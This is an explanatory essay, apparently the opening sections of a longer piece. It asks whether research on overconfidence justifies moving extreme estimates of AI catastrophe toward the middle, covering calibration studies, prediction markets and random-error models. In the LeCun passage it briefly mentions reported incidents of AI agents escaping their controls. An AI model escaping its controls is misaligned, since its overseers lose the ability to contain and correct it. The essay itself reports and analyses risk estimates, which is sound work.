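# Does overconfidence research justify moderating extreme estimates of AI catastrophe?

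## Extreme estimates of AI catastrophe and the argument for moderating them

An AI catastrophe is a very large loss of life, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by artificial intelligence. Human extinction is its most severe form. Researchers, executives and commentators often estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, or "p(doom)", and their answers range from practically zero to practically certain. Psychologists have found that people who state very high or very low probabilities are wrong far more often than those probabilities imply. This seems to suggest that people with extreme estimates should move toward the middle. That advice may be sound, but the psychological research is only part of the case for it. The rest depends on what each estimate covers and on decisions that the phrase "toward the middle" leaves open.

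### Who stands near the ends

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about AI safety, is about as certain of AI catastrophe as anyone. In Digital Disruption's interview *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host put his figure for human extinction by AI within a hundred years at 99.99% and asked whether a couple of nines were missing. "Keep adding nines," Yampolskiy answered. He argues that companies are on course to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. He compares expecting it to be safe to expecting a perpetual motion machine. He adds nines because he meets people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own. If his reasons leave humanity one chance in 10,000, and a second, unrelated set of reasons leaves one chance in ten, the two together leave one in 100,000. That multiplication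 works only if the reasons are unrelated, and most of them presumably share the assumption that somebody builds a superintelligence.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, sounds equally sure but makes a different, conditional claim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with the institute's cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligence made with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. Yudkowsky declines to turn this claim into a percentage, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). When a podcast host asked Soares about the next ten years, he gave a much less extreme figure, which Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports as "More than 50% that we don’t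 have a decade". He added that he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable.

The two statements are consistent. Someone who gives extinction, say, a 99% chance once superintelligence exists, and gives superintelligence a slightly better than even chance of arriving within the decade, ends up with a little above a 50% chance of extinction in that decade. Critics who call Soares overconfident have to challenge the conditional claim, because his ten-year figure is already near 50%.

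Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is at the other end. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline, however, referred to a recent string of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their controls, not to extinction. LeCun named no probability or date. He comes closest in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), where he calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but converting that to a number would require an estimate for nuclear war.

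In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejects extinction by 2030, mainly because he has never seen anyone explain in detail how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it. He presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, so his flat "no" about 2030 and Soares's "more than 50%" for a period ending in 2036 could, strictly speaking, both be right.

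Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI, gives the lowest explicit estimate. Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, quotes him as putting the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Narayanan argues that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data center, so no single system can take control of the future. In the debate itself, he said "probably 0%", with "maybe 5% on the high end". Someone unsure whether the chance is 0% or 5% effectively holds an estimate between the two, which is above zero. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that a silicon substrate will replace every human body by 2050, which he doesn't count as doom, though other people would.

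Many well-known figures fall between these extremes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in September 2026 that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next ten years, International Business Times reports. He has also told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", a remark Axios quotes alongside his estimates. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, counting unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. Hinton's and Ord's estimates differ substantially because a 10% risk per decade, if it stayed constant, would add up to about 65% over a century.

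### Credences, calibration and odds

A credence is a probability that measures how strongly a person believes a claim. All the percentages above are credences, and none of them came from counting how often something has happened.

A person is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often their claims turn out to be true. For example, about 90% of the claims to which they give a 90% probability are true. Calibration is a property of a whole set of claims, so a single outcome is little evidence of it. In this argument, overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the record of outcomes supports.

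Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. People can show it by giving probabilities too near 0 or 1, or by giving ranges that are too narrow, so even a moderate estimate can be overprecise. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA wrote that his first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" He thought that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of research. One reader replied that the factor may just reflect rounding, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can be off by at most a factor of the square root of 10, or roughly 3.

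Much of the argument is easier to follow in odds than in percentages, because percentages make differences near 0% and 100% hard to see. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are 0 at a probability of 50%, rise without limit as the probability approaches 100%, and fall without limit as it approaches 0%.

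| Probability | Odds (for : against) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 : 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 : 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 : 1 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.01% | 1 : 9,999 | −9.21 |

Each further nine in a probability adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, but only a tenth as many percentage points as the nine before it. People easily miss this, as reports of Yampolskiy's own figure show. He gave the podcaster Lex Fridman 99.9% for the next hundred years, according to Business Insider, and VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* used the same number in June 2026, while Axios and his interviewer at Digital Disruption cite 99.99%. The two figures differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the higher one reduces the chance of survival from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

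"Literally zero" isn't in the table because its log-odds are minus infinity. Under Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies a person's existing odds by some factor. Zero times any factor is zero, so no evidence could change the estimate of someone who meant it literally.

### The argument and where it came from

With these terms the case for moderating can be put in three premises.

1. People who state extreme probabilities are wrong far more often than they say.
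2. The same holds for estimates of AI catastrophe.
3. The right correction is to move such estimates toward the middle.

The conclusion is that near-certain and near-zero estimates of AI catastrophe should both become more moderate.

The findings behind this argument have been in the literature on global catastrophe since at least 2008, when Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* summarized the psychology of judgment for people who assess such risks. He is a little odd as a source, given his current position. In the chapter, he worried about experts who dismiss a danger too quickly. He recalled the physicist Enrico Fermi answering "Nuts!" to the proposal that a chain reaction could power a nuclear weapon. He also cited the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight because its designers had left a reaction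 in lithium-7 out of the calculation. He reported laboratory findings that people who put the odds of being right at a million to one or more were right only about 90% of the time. When an expert calls something "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precisely confirmed model, he concluded, the calibration is "probably more like 20 to 1", though he added that this conversion isn't exact.

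He also applied the lesson to himself. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, but by the time he wrote the chapter this looked to him "like complete gibberish".

Yudkowsky also limited the argument by distinguishing confident opinions from calculations made strictly from actuarial data or a well-confirmed model. Experts who announce a one-in-a-million chance have surely been wrong more than once in a million times, but combinatorics gives the right odds for a lottery ticket, since ticket sellers would otherwise go broke. He called calibration research "dangerous knowledge" because people are tempted to use it only on their opponents. He made a rule of not discussing it with an audience before he had explained confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that favors what one already believes. He thought that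 anyone who wants to accuse someone else of a psychological error should first find factual errors in that person's claims, and that the psychology doesn't matter if there are none.

### Which parts are empirical

Premise 1 is an ordinary empirical claim. Researchers can test it by collecting thousands of answers, looking up or waiting for the truth, and counting how many answers were right. The result is an average over people and questions, so even a very solid result doesn't show whether a particular person errs on a particular question.

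Nobody can check Premise 2 in the same way, even though it also sounds empirical. No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. A commenter on MichaelA's post noted that one could test Ord's calibration on other sets of events and see how it varies between them, but could then only hope that it generalizes to the events in his book. The premise is an inference from other questions to this one, and its strength depends on how similar they are.

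Yampolskiy and Narayanan both reason from a few general claims about how AI or markets behave, not from actuarial data, so Yudkowsky's exception doesn't justify either extreme estimate. When asked why he doesn't say 100%, Yampolskiy said that his argument might contain a mistake and that humanity might have the sense to build only narrow tools. His estimate of 99.99% leaves only a one in ten thousand chance that either is true, which is a lot of confidence to place in even a good argument. Narayanan's estimate of zero leaves no chance that he is wrong to claim that the cost of data centers will hold every AI in check.

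Unlike the premises before it, Premise 3 is a rule about what to do with an estimate. Experiments on trivia questions or weather forecasts therefore cannot establish it for AI catastrophe, and the rule is incomplete until someone makes three choices.

Anyone who moderates an extreme estimate has to decide how far to move it. Moving Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% a tenth of the way toward 50% gives about 95%, and moving it halfway gives about 75%.

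The scale matters at least as much. Moving halfway to 50% in log-odds, rather than in percentage points, lowers an estimate of 99.99% only to 99%. The same step raises an estimate of 0.01% to 25% in percentage points, but to 1% in log-odds. Few people who put the chance at one in ten thousand would accept 25% as a modest correction. The log-odds method can't moderate an estimate of exactly zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, and half of that is still minus infinity.

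The same ambiguity affects Yudkowsky's conversion of million-to-one odds to 20 to 1. In log-odds, the conversion keeps about 22% of the original value. Yudkowsky never claimed it was a general rule, but applying it as one would lower Yampolskiy's estimate from 99.99% to about 88%. In percentage points, the same conversion moves a probability just under a tenth of the way to 50%, which would lower Yampolskiy's estimate only to about 95%.

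Moderating an estimate also requires choosing a value to move it toward, and the psychological research doesn't single out 50%. If the target is 10%, like Ord's estimate, moving a 99.99% estimate halfway gives 55% measured in percentage points, or 97% in log-odds. An estimate near zero becomes more extreme if the target is even lower, although "toward the middle" suggests the opposite.

The debate between Narayanan and his host, Liron Shapira, was partly about this last choice. Shapira objected that an estimate of zero falls outside the epistemological "sane zone", which is an informal version of the argument for moderation. Narayanan replied that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050, so the people who do are the outliers. Each was asking the other to move toward the middle, but they disagreed about where the middle was.

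## How often near-certain and near-impossible judgments are wrong

Premise 1, that people who state extreme probabilities are wrong far more often than those probabilities imply, draws heavily on the experiments in *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977), which is also the source of Yudkowsky's figure for million-to-one judgments. The overconfidence in those experiments was about as severe as its reputation suggests. But the participants were answering quiz questions, and some people who repeatedly make one kind of judgment and soon learn whether they were right have done much better.

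### Certainty about quiz questions

The first experiment used general-knowledge questions, such as what absinthe is, in four formats. Some participants filled in a blank and gave the probability that their answer was right. Others read a single statement, for example that absinthe is a precious stone, and gave the probability that it was true. In the other two formats, participants saw two possible answers. They either chose one and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right, or gave a probability from 0% to 100% for an answer the experimenters had chosen.

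People were overconfident in every format. Answers they called certain were wrong about 17% to 28% of the time, and statements they gave no chance of being true were true about 20% to 30% of the time.

Participants may have misunderstood probabilities or rounded 97% up to 100%, so the second experiment asked for odds, which have no upper limit. Participants saw 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, chose the one they thought killed more people in the United States, and stated the odds that they were right. The fourth experiment also asked for odds. For each of these two experiments, the table shows how often participants were right at some of the odds they used most, and how many answers each figure is based on.

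| Stated odds | Accuracy if calibrated | Experiment 2: correct (answers) | Experiment 4: correct (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 53% (644) | 53% (861) |
| 3:1 | 75% | 71% (189) | 76% (157) |
| 10:1 | 91% | 66% (1,167) | 74% (376) |
| 100:1 | 99% | 73% (1,180) | 80% (376) |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% (862) | 88% (334) |
| 10,000:1 | 99.99% | 87% (459) | 89% (263) |
| 100,000:1 | 99.999% | 85% (163) | 92% (134) |
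| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% (157) | 94% (360) |

Participants were close to calibrated when they gave odds of up to about 3:1. At higher odds, accuracy still rose with the stated odds, but far too slowly. In Experiment 2, answers given odds of 100:1 were right 73% of the time, or about 2.7:1, and answers given odds of 1,000,000:1 were right 90% of the time, or 9:1. Over that range, each tenfold increase in the stated odds went with an increase of about 35% in the actual odds, compared with the tenfold increase expected of a calibrated person. In Experiment 4, the increase was about 41%.

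Answers given at odds of a million to one were therefore among the more trustworthy in these experiments. But about 16 of the 157 such answers in Experiment 2 were wrong, while a calibrated person would expect about one mistake in a million. Yampolskiy's 99.99% corresponds to the 10,000:1 row, where participants were right a little under 90% of the time. The discussion of premise 2 covers whether a guess about leukemia and drowning is a fair comparison for a claim about superintelligence.

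The experimenters also tried to reduce overconfidence by giving a twenty-minute lecture before the third experiment on how odds relate to probabilities, with a chart for converting one into the other. The lecture made participants more cautious. They gave odds of 100:1 or more in fewer than a fifth of their answers, compared with about two-fifths in Experiment 2. But when they gave odds of 1,000:1, they were right only 84% of the time (219 answers), which justifies odds of only about 5:1.

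Participants might also have given extreme odds because nothing depended on them. In Experiment 4, the researchers asked 42 participants whether they would bet money on the answers to which they had given odds of 50:1 or better. According to "Overconfidence", a chapter of Plous's textbook on judgment, 39 were willing, and their mistakes would have cost them more than $140 in total. The researchers then played the bets for real with another group. Thirteen of 19 people agreed to play, got 12% of those questions wrong, and would each have lost between $1 and $11 if the experimenters hadn't waived the debts. The sums were small, but the participants evidently believed the odds they gave.

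People make a similar mistake when they give ranges instead of probabilities. Plous cites a 1982 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips of studies that asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of an unknown quantity. Across nearly 15,000 judgments, the true value fell outside the range 32% of the time.

Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so none of these error rates should be treated as a constant of human psychology. In other experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Plous summarizes, overconfidence was greatest when people did little better than chance. It shrank as accuracy rose, and above about 80% correct people were often underconfident. Causes of death are a hard subject for most people, so easier pairs would presumably have produced fewer errors at odds of a million to one, though probably still more than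 one in a million. Random error in people's judgments can also produce part of the pattern, even if people have no general tendency to be overconfident.

### Political events that experts called impossible

Quiz questions are about facts that somebody already knows, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts by people with relevant expertise. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields like political science, economics and journalism. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book on skilled forecasters, about 15% of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. The review doesn't give the number of predictions behind each percentage, which must be smaller than the total.

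Tetlock's question format makes those figures easier to interpret. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that an expert typically saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them. An expert who believed an outcome had a 4% chance therefore had to give it either 0 points, meaning "impossible", or 1 point, meaning 10%, and probably gave it 0.

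Rounding accounts for some of the errors, but not most of them. If calibrated experts had rounded to the nearest step, a zero would have stood for anything from 0% to 5%, and at most 5% of the events rated zero would have happened. In fact, 15% did. At the top of the scale, rounding explains at most 5 percentage points of the 27% error rate.

The three-way format also provides a baseline for judging how much the experts knew. One of the three outcomes always happens, so picking at random would be right a third of the time. Outcomes the experts dismissed happened less than half that often, and their sure things came true 73% of the time. As in the 1977 experiments, the extreme answers were informative, but less so than the experts claimed. Tetlock's conclusion that experts did little better than a "dart-throwing chimp" is better known than this detail. He and his coauthors later complained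 in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers eager to expose pseudo-experts often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

On Tetlock's scale, someone who gives AI catastrophe a 3% chance and someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance would both have to answer zero. His figures are evidence against trusting experts who call an event impossible, but they can't show whether experts who would have said one in a million were any more accurate than those who would have said 3%.

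### Groups with better records

In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked bridge players to estimate the chance that a contract, the number of tricks one side has committed to win, would succeed. The expert players were very well calibrated, so the study is a standard counterexample to the claim that everyone is overconfident. Plous lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service as people who show little or no overconfidence.

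Weather forecasters are probably the best known of these groups. Plous plots their forecasts of rain and snow next to physicians' estimates of whether a patient had pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, while the physicians were much too sure that patients were ill. Both groups were highly trained professionals working on real cases, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference.

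Superforecasters, whom Tetlock and his colleagues selected for their excellent records on short-range questions, are a more recent case. They came out of the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in government-sponsored forecasting tournaments. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues write that the project won each year by a wide margin because it was quicker than its rivals to push probabilities toward 0 for things that didn't happen and toward 1 for things that did. They attribute its success to talent-spotting, training in probability, teamwork, putting the best forecasters together in elite teams, and algorithms for combining forecasts.

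These results don't show how accurate these people are at the far ends of the scale. Plous and Mellers and colleagues describe overall performance, not how often forecasts of, say, 1% or 99% were wrong. The tournament scores are especially uninformative here. The organizers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 1% about events that happen 3% of the time understates their probability by a factor of three, but this worsens the forecaster's score by an average of only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004 points per question. By comparison, a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Somebody could therefore win such a tournament comfortably and still be badly miscalibrated about rare events.

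### Market prices near zero and one

Testing calibration below 5% and above 95% takes a very large number of forecasts, which prediction markets now supply. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders and journalists commonly read a price of 3 cents as a 3% chance.

The largest recent count is in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which analyzed trades on Polymarket, an online prediction market, from November 2022 to March 2026. In markets whose outcome was known, traders had bought contracts 100.7 million times at prices below 10 cents and 58.7 million times at 90 cents or more. The contracts bought below 10 cents cost an average of 1.17 cents and paid out a little under 1% of the time, 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Those bought at 90 cents or more paid out 0.82 percentage points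 more often than their prices implied.

The Polymarket errors are much smaller than those in the 1977 study. In Experiment 2 of that study, when participants stated odds of 100:1, those odds were too high by a factor of about 37. The odds for the cheap contracts on Polymarket were off by a factor of about 1.25.

Fischhoff's participants and Tetlock's experts said "impossible" about things that happened fairly often, but Polymarket's prices erred in the other direction. Its traders, taken together, paid slightly too much for unlikely outcomes and slightly too little for likely ones, so the prices were not extreme enough. Economists have known about this pattern, called the favorite–longshot bias, since they found it in horse racing in the 1940s. Moderating a price with this bias would make it less accurate.

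Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also report returns for narrower tails. Together, purchases below 5 cents lost 17.9% of the money spent, so the events happened about 82% as often as the prices implied. Purchases at 95 cents or more gained 0.56%. The result for the cheap contracts depends heavily on the weighting. If each separately traded question counts equally, regardless of how much traders spent on it, the loss below 5 cents falls to 0.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If all the questions about one event, such as an election, count as a single case, the loss becomes a gain of 8%. The result for contracts priced near $1 is steadier, at least with the 90-cent cutoff, where buyers made a small gain under every weighting.

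The hundred million purchases also represent far fewer independent forecasts, since thousands of traders may have bet on the same election. The cheap purchases covered about 576,000 questions and the expensive ones about 443,000. Two-thirds of all purchases in the study concerned cryptocurrencies. In politics, which is probably closer to what people mean when they cite Tetlock, traders who bought below 10 cents lost 46% of their money, so political longshots happened only about half as often as their prices implied.

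On Kalshi, a federally licensed exchange in the United States, the bias is larger. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, collected prices for 46,282 contracts up to April 2025, taking the last price before closing and, where they could, one price for each of the ten days before that. They had 106,209 prices from 1 to 10 cents and exactly as many from 90 to 99 cents. These are the same 106,209 forecasts counted twice, because whoever sells "yes" at 4 cents is in effect buying "no" at 96. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, far more than Kalshi's fees can explain. Becker, in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, used 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025 and found a milder version of the bias, with contracts at 5 cents winning 4.18% of the time rather than the 5% their price implied.

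Averages like these can hide differences in calibration across time and subject. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, looked at 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports markets and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but well off as it approached expiry. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi with Polymarket, warns that pooling different subjects can hide large differences in calibration between them. Bürgi and colleagues recount an older result for contracts with a long time to run. On InTrade, an earlier market, prices well before closing were too high for longshots and too low for favorites, and these deviations disappeared near closing. One explanation is that traders discount money they will receive much later, so a nearly certain contract may trade at 97 cents just because nobody wants to tie up that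 money for a year to earn three cents.

A market price also doesn't measure any one trader's belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which a price p is compatible with an average belief among traders anywhere from p² to 2p − p². For a price of 5 cents, that range is 0.25% to 9.75%. Market prices can be accurate for unlikely events even when many traders are wrong, because someone who pays 10 cents for a 1% chance gives others a reason to sell. These data are good evidence that a method can produce accurate probabilities near 0% and 100%, but much weaker evidence that a person can do so alone.

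### What the accurate forecasters have in common

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that whether experts are well calibrated depends mostly on whether they have had the chance to learn. Weather forecasters have a great deal of relevant information, including the output of statistical models, and they routinely put numbers on their uncertainty. They make the same kind of forecast under many different conditions and find out what happened. Because nothing they do affects the rain, the outcome is a clean test of the forecast.

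Most people get less clear feedback on their judgments. Wright and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn about a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. Those customers then tip badly, and the waiter concludes that he is a good judge of customers. A physician who treats a patient for pneumonia may have a similar problem, since the patient's recovery doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

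Most of the good records come from settings where similar questions recur and the answers arrive quickly. A bridge player learns within minutes whether the contract succeeded, then plays another hand. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, the most common lifetime of a Kalshi market was 24 hours, with questions like tomorrow's top temperature in a given city. The 1977 participants had nothing comparable, because they saw each question once and it had little to do with the one before.

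More information doesn't replace feedback on the accuracy of one's judgments. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a long case history of one patient in four installments. He asked them the same questions after each, without telling them how accurate their answers were. Plous reports that they became more confident with every installment, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

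Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. Wright and colleagues mention a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands occur. The researchers thought the dealers had no reason to pay attention. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket traders at every level of experience lost money on longshots, even though losing money is very noticeable feedback.

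In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and were told afterward how they had done. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, yet they kept predicting better results than they got. Keren's experts were well calibrated, but they were judging whether a particular contract would succeed rather than how they would perform over a whole session. Being well calibrated about one question evidently doesn't guarantee being well calibrated about another, even within the same game.

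Wright and colleagues recommend that analysts check whether a person has had a real opportunity to learn from outcomes before asking that person for a probability. If not, they think an analyst can at most make sure that the person's probabilities are consistent with one another. No one estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has had that opportunity.

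## Bias, random error and regression toward the average

People with no general tendency to overestimate what they know would still make some of the errors found in these studies if their judgments were inconsistent. The error rates are therefore weaker evidence of such a bias than they seem. Correcting for inconsistency doesn't always mean moving an estimate toward 50%.

### One set of answers, two opposite results

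By the early 1990s, psychologists had two bodies of research on probability judgments that seemed to contradict each other. In one, researchers started from the objective probability of an event, looked at the probabilities people gave it, and found that these weren't extreme enough. In the other, which includes the calibration studies, researchers started from the stated probability, counted how often such answers were right, and found that people were overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on how they sorted it. A model in which people report their true judgments with random error also produced both results.

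A made-up example shows how this can happen. A forecaster judges 1,000 claims on a five-step scale of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Her private judgments are perfectly calibrated. She puts 400 claims at 50%, 200 each at 30% and 70%, and 100 each at 10% and 90%. But when she writes her answers down, she slips one step up a quarter of the time and one step down a quarter of the time. A slip past either end of the scale leaves the answer unchanged.

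She privately puts 100 claims at 90% and 200 at 70%, but she writes down the other figure for a quarter of each group. Her written answers for the first 100 claims therefore average 85%, which makes her look underconfident. She also looks overconfident, because only 82% of the claims she marks 90% come true. Those 125 claims include 75 that she privately puts at 90% and 50 that she puts at 70%. More answers move into the top category than out of it because she has twice as many claims at 70% as at 90%.

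The second way of sorting is the relevant one for people reading published estimates of AI catastrophe, because they see what the forecaster wrote down but not the judgment behind it.

### How far to discount an extreme report

The size of the discount follows from a simple model in log-odds. Suppose that for some class of questions the true values T, meaning the log-odds a person would report without error, vary around a mean m with variance s². Each report R equals T plus an error that averages zero, has variance e² and is unrelated to T. The variance of the reports is then s² + e², and their covariance with the true values is s². If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of T from a report is the regression line, whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the reports:

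best estimate of T = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (R − m)

The best estimate of the true value therefore lies a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the way from the mean to the report, or halfway if the two variances are equal. A stated 99% has log-odds of 4.60, so with a mean of 50% and equal variances, the best estimate has log-odds of 2.30, which is odds of about 10:1 or a probability of about 91%. The 91% figure is the median of the true probabilities that could lie behind the report. Somewhat fewer than 91% of such claims would come true, because the true probability can fall further below 91% than above it.

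The table shows how to read a stated 99% under other assumptions.

| Error variance | Fraction of the way from mean to report | Class average 50% | Class average 10% | Class average 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of s² | 0.90 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Equal to s² | 0.50 | 90.9% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Three times s² | 0.25 | 75.9% | 37.8% | 9.1% |

Every extreme report in this model needs some adjustment toward the class average, even though nobody is biased. The adjustment is small when reports are precise and grows as they get noisier. With enough noise, the average can matter more than the report.

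The discount also moves an estimate toward the average of its class, which can mean moving it away from 50%. If the variances are equal and the class average is 1%, a stated 2% should be adjusted to about 1.4%. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, make a similar point about extremizing, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. If forecasters all start from 70% and their private information lowers the group's average to 60%, extremizing raises the forecast even though the new information lowered it. They propose pushing forecasts away from the shared starting point instead. This doesn't settle which average to use for AI catastrophe.

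Researchers can estimate the fraction by asking people the same questions twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between the two sets of log-odds equals s²/(s² + e²). This method detects only errors that change between occasions. Yampolskiy would presumably give much the same number next month, but he could be making the same mistake both times.

Random error probably isn't the whole explanation for the 1977 results. Between stated odds of 100:1 and 1,000,000:1 in the second experiment, the actual log-odds rose only about 13% as fast as the stated ones. For the model to produce a slope this low from random error alone, the variance of the errors would have to be more than six times that of the true values. That is a lot of noise, though it's possible on a scale with no upper limit, where one person may write 50:1 and another 10,000:1 for the same feeling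 of being fairly sure.

### Why very small risks may come out too large

Random errors don't cancel out in averages of estimates near 0% or 100%. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) observe in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that errors at the ends of the probability scale "have only one way to go". If someone thinks an event is practically impossible, random error can make their estimate much too high but barely too low.

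Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, but the problem returns when people average percentages. Suppose the right answer is 1%, and two people misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions. One says 0.1% and the other about 9.2%. Their average is 4.6%, more than four times the right answer, even though their errors cancel exactly in log-odds. Peker and Wilkening list this error toward the middle of the scale among the reasons group averages tend to overstate the chance of unlikely events.

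So a reader may have to correct a single estimate and a group average in opposite directions. The 0.1% estimate was too low, but the two-person average was too high. A survey mean of 5% for some remote catastrophe could be too high even if many of the people who answered "practically zero" were overconfident.

### Saying 50% instead of "I don't know"

Some people inflate small risks by answering 50% when they have no idea. In *Fifty–fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and showed an odd bump in answers at 50. In their two studies, the bump appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when the scale offered explicit options. They concluded that some people had used 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they had no idea. A few such answers can distort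 an average. If 95 people out of 100 give a risk of 0.1% and the other five say 50%, the mean is 2.6%.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. The bump at 50 was a bigger problem with words alone than with numbers, whether or not the numbers were accompanied by words.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, found that doubt also pulls people's estimates partway toward 50%. In their main experiment on beliefs, 500 people learned that a computer had picked one of two bags, each containing 100 balls, with known numbers of red and blue. They also knew each bag's chance of being picked, which ranged from 1% to 99%. The computer drew one, three or five balls from the bag, and participants estimated the probability that it had picked a particular bag. More accurate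 estimates gave them a better chance of winning $10. Bayes's rule gives the correct answer to such a problem. Afterward, participants said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Enke and Graeber call any doubt about this cognitive uncertainty, and participants reported some for 93% of their answers.

If the correct answer rose by one percentage point, a perfect reasoner's answer would also rise by one point. Answers rose by about 0.71 points on average among participants who reported no doubt, and by about 0.50 among those with 50% cognitive uncertainty. According to the fitted line, when the correct answer was 90%, the average answer was 83% for participants with no doubt and 70% for those with 50% uncertainty. When the correct answer was 10%, the averages were 27% and 31%.

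To test whether difficulty was responsible, Enke and Graeber gave some participants the same kinds of problems with the probabilities written as arithmetic, such as (7×6/2 − 11)% for 10%. This raised cognitive uncertainty by 48% and moved answers further toward the middle. They found a similar pattern when they asked 1,000 people for the chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500 would be worth less than a certain amount a year later. The less sure people were of their answer, the more they overstated the chance of historically rare outcomes and understated the chance of common ones.

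Enke and Graeber sorted answers by the correct probability, so these results don't show that people who say 99% are too cautious. Erev and colleagues found underconfidence when they sorted data that way, and Enke and Graeber accept that random answering could produce their own pattern. They are equally open to the explanation that a person's answer is a weighted average of the probability they work out and a default, which was very close to 50% in the ball problems. If so, the person giving the estimate has already applied the shrinkage formula, and a reader who applied it again might move the estimate too far.

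In April 2011, intelligence officers told Barack Obama that the chance of finding Osama bin Laden in a compound in Abbottabad was between 30% and 95%. Obama replied, "This is 50:50," which Enke and Graeber, in their own summary, *Cognitive uncertainty*, take to mean "I don't know". If so, it would be a mistake to treat his 50% as a more careful estimate than the officers' figures just because it was in the middle.

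### Unrepresentative questions

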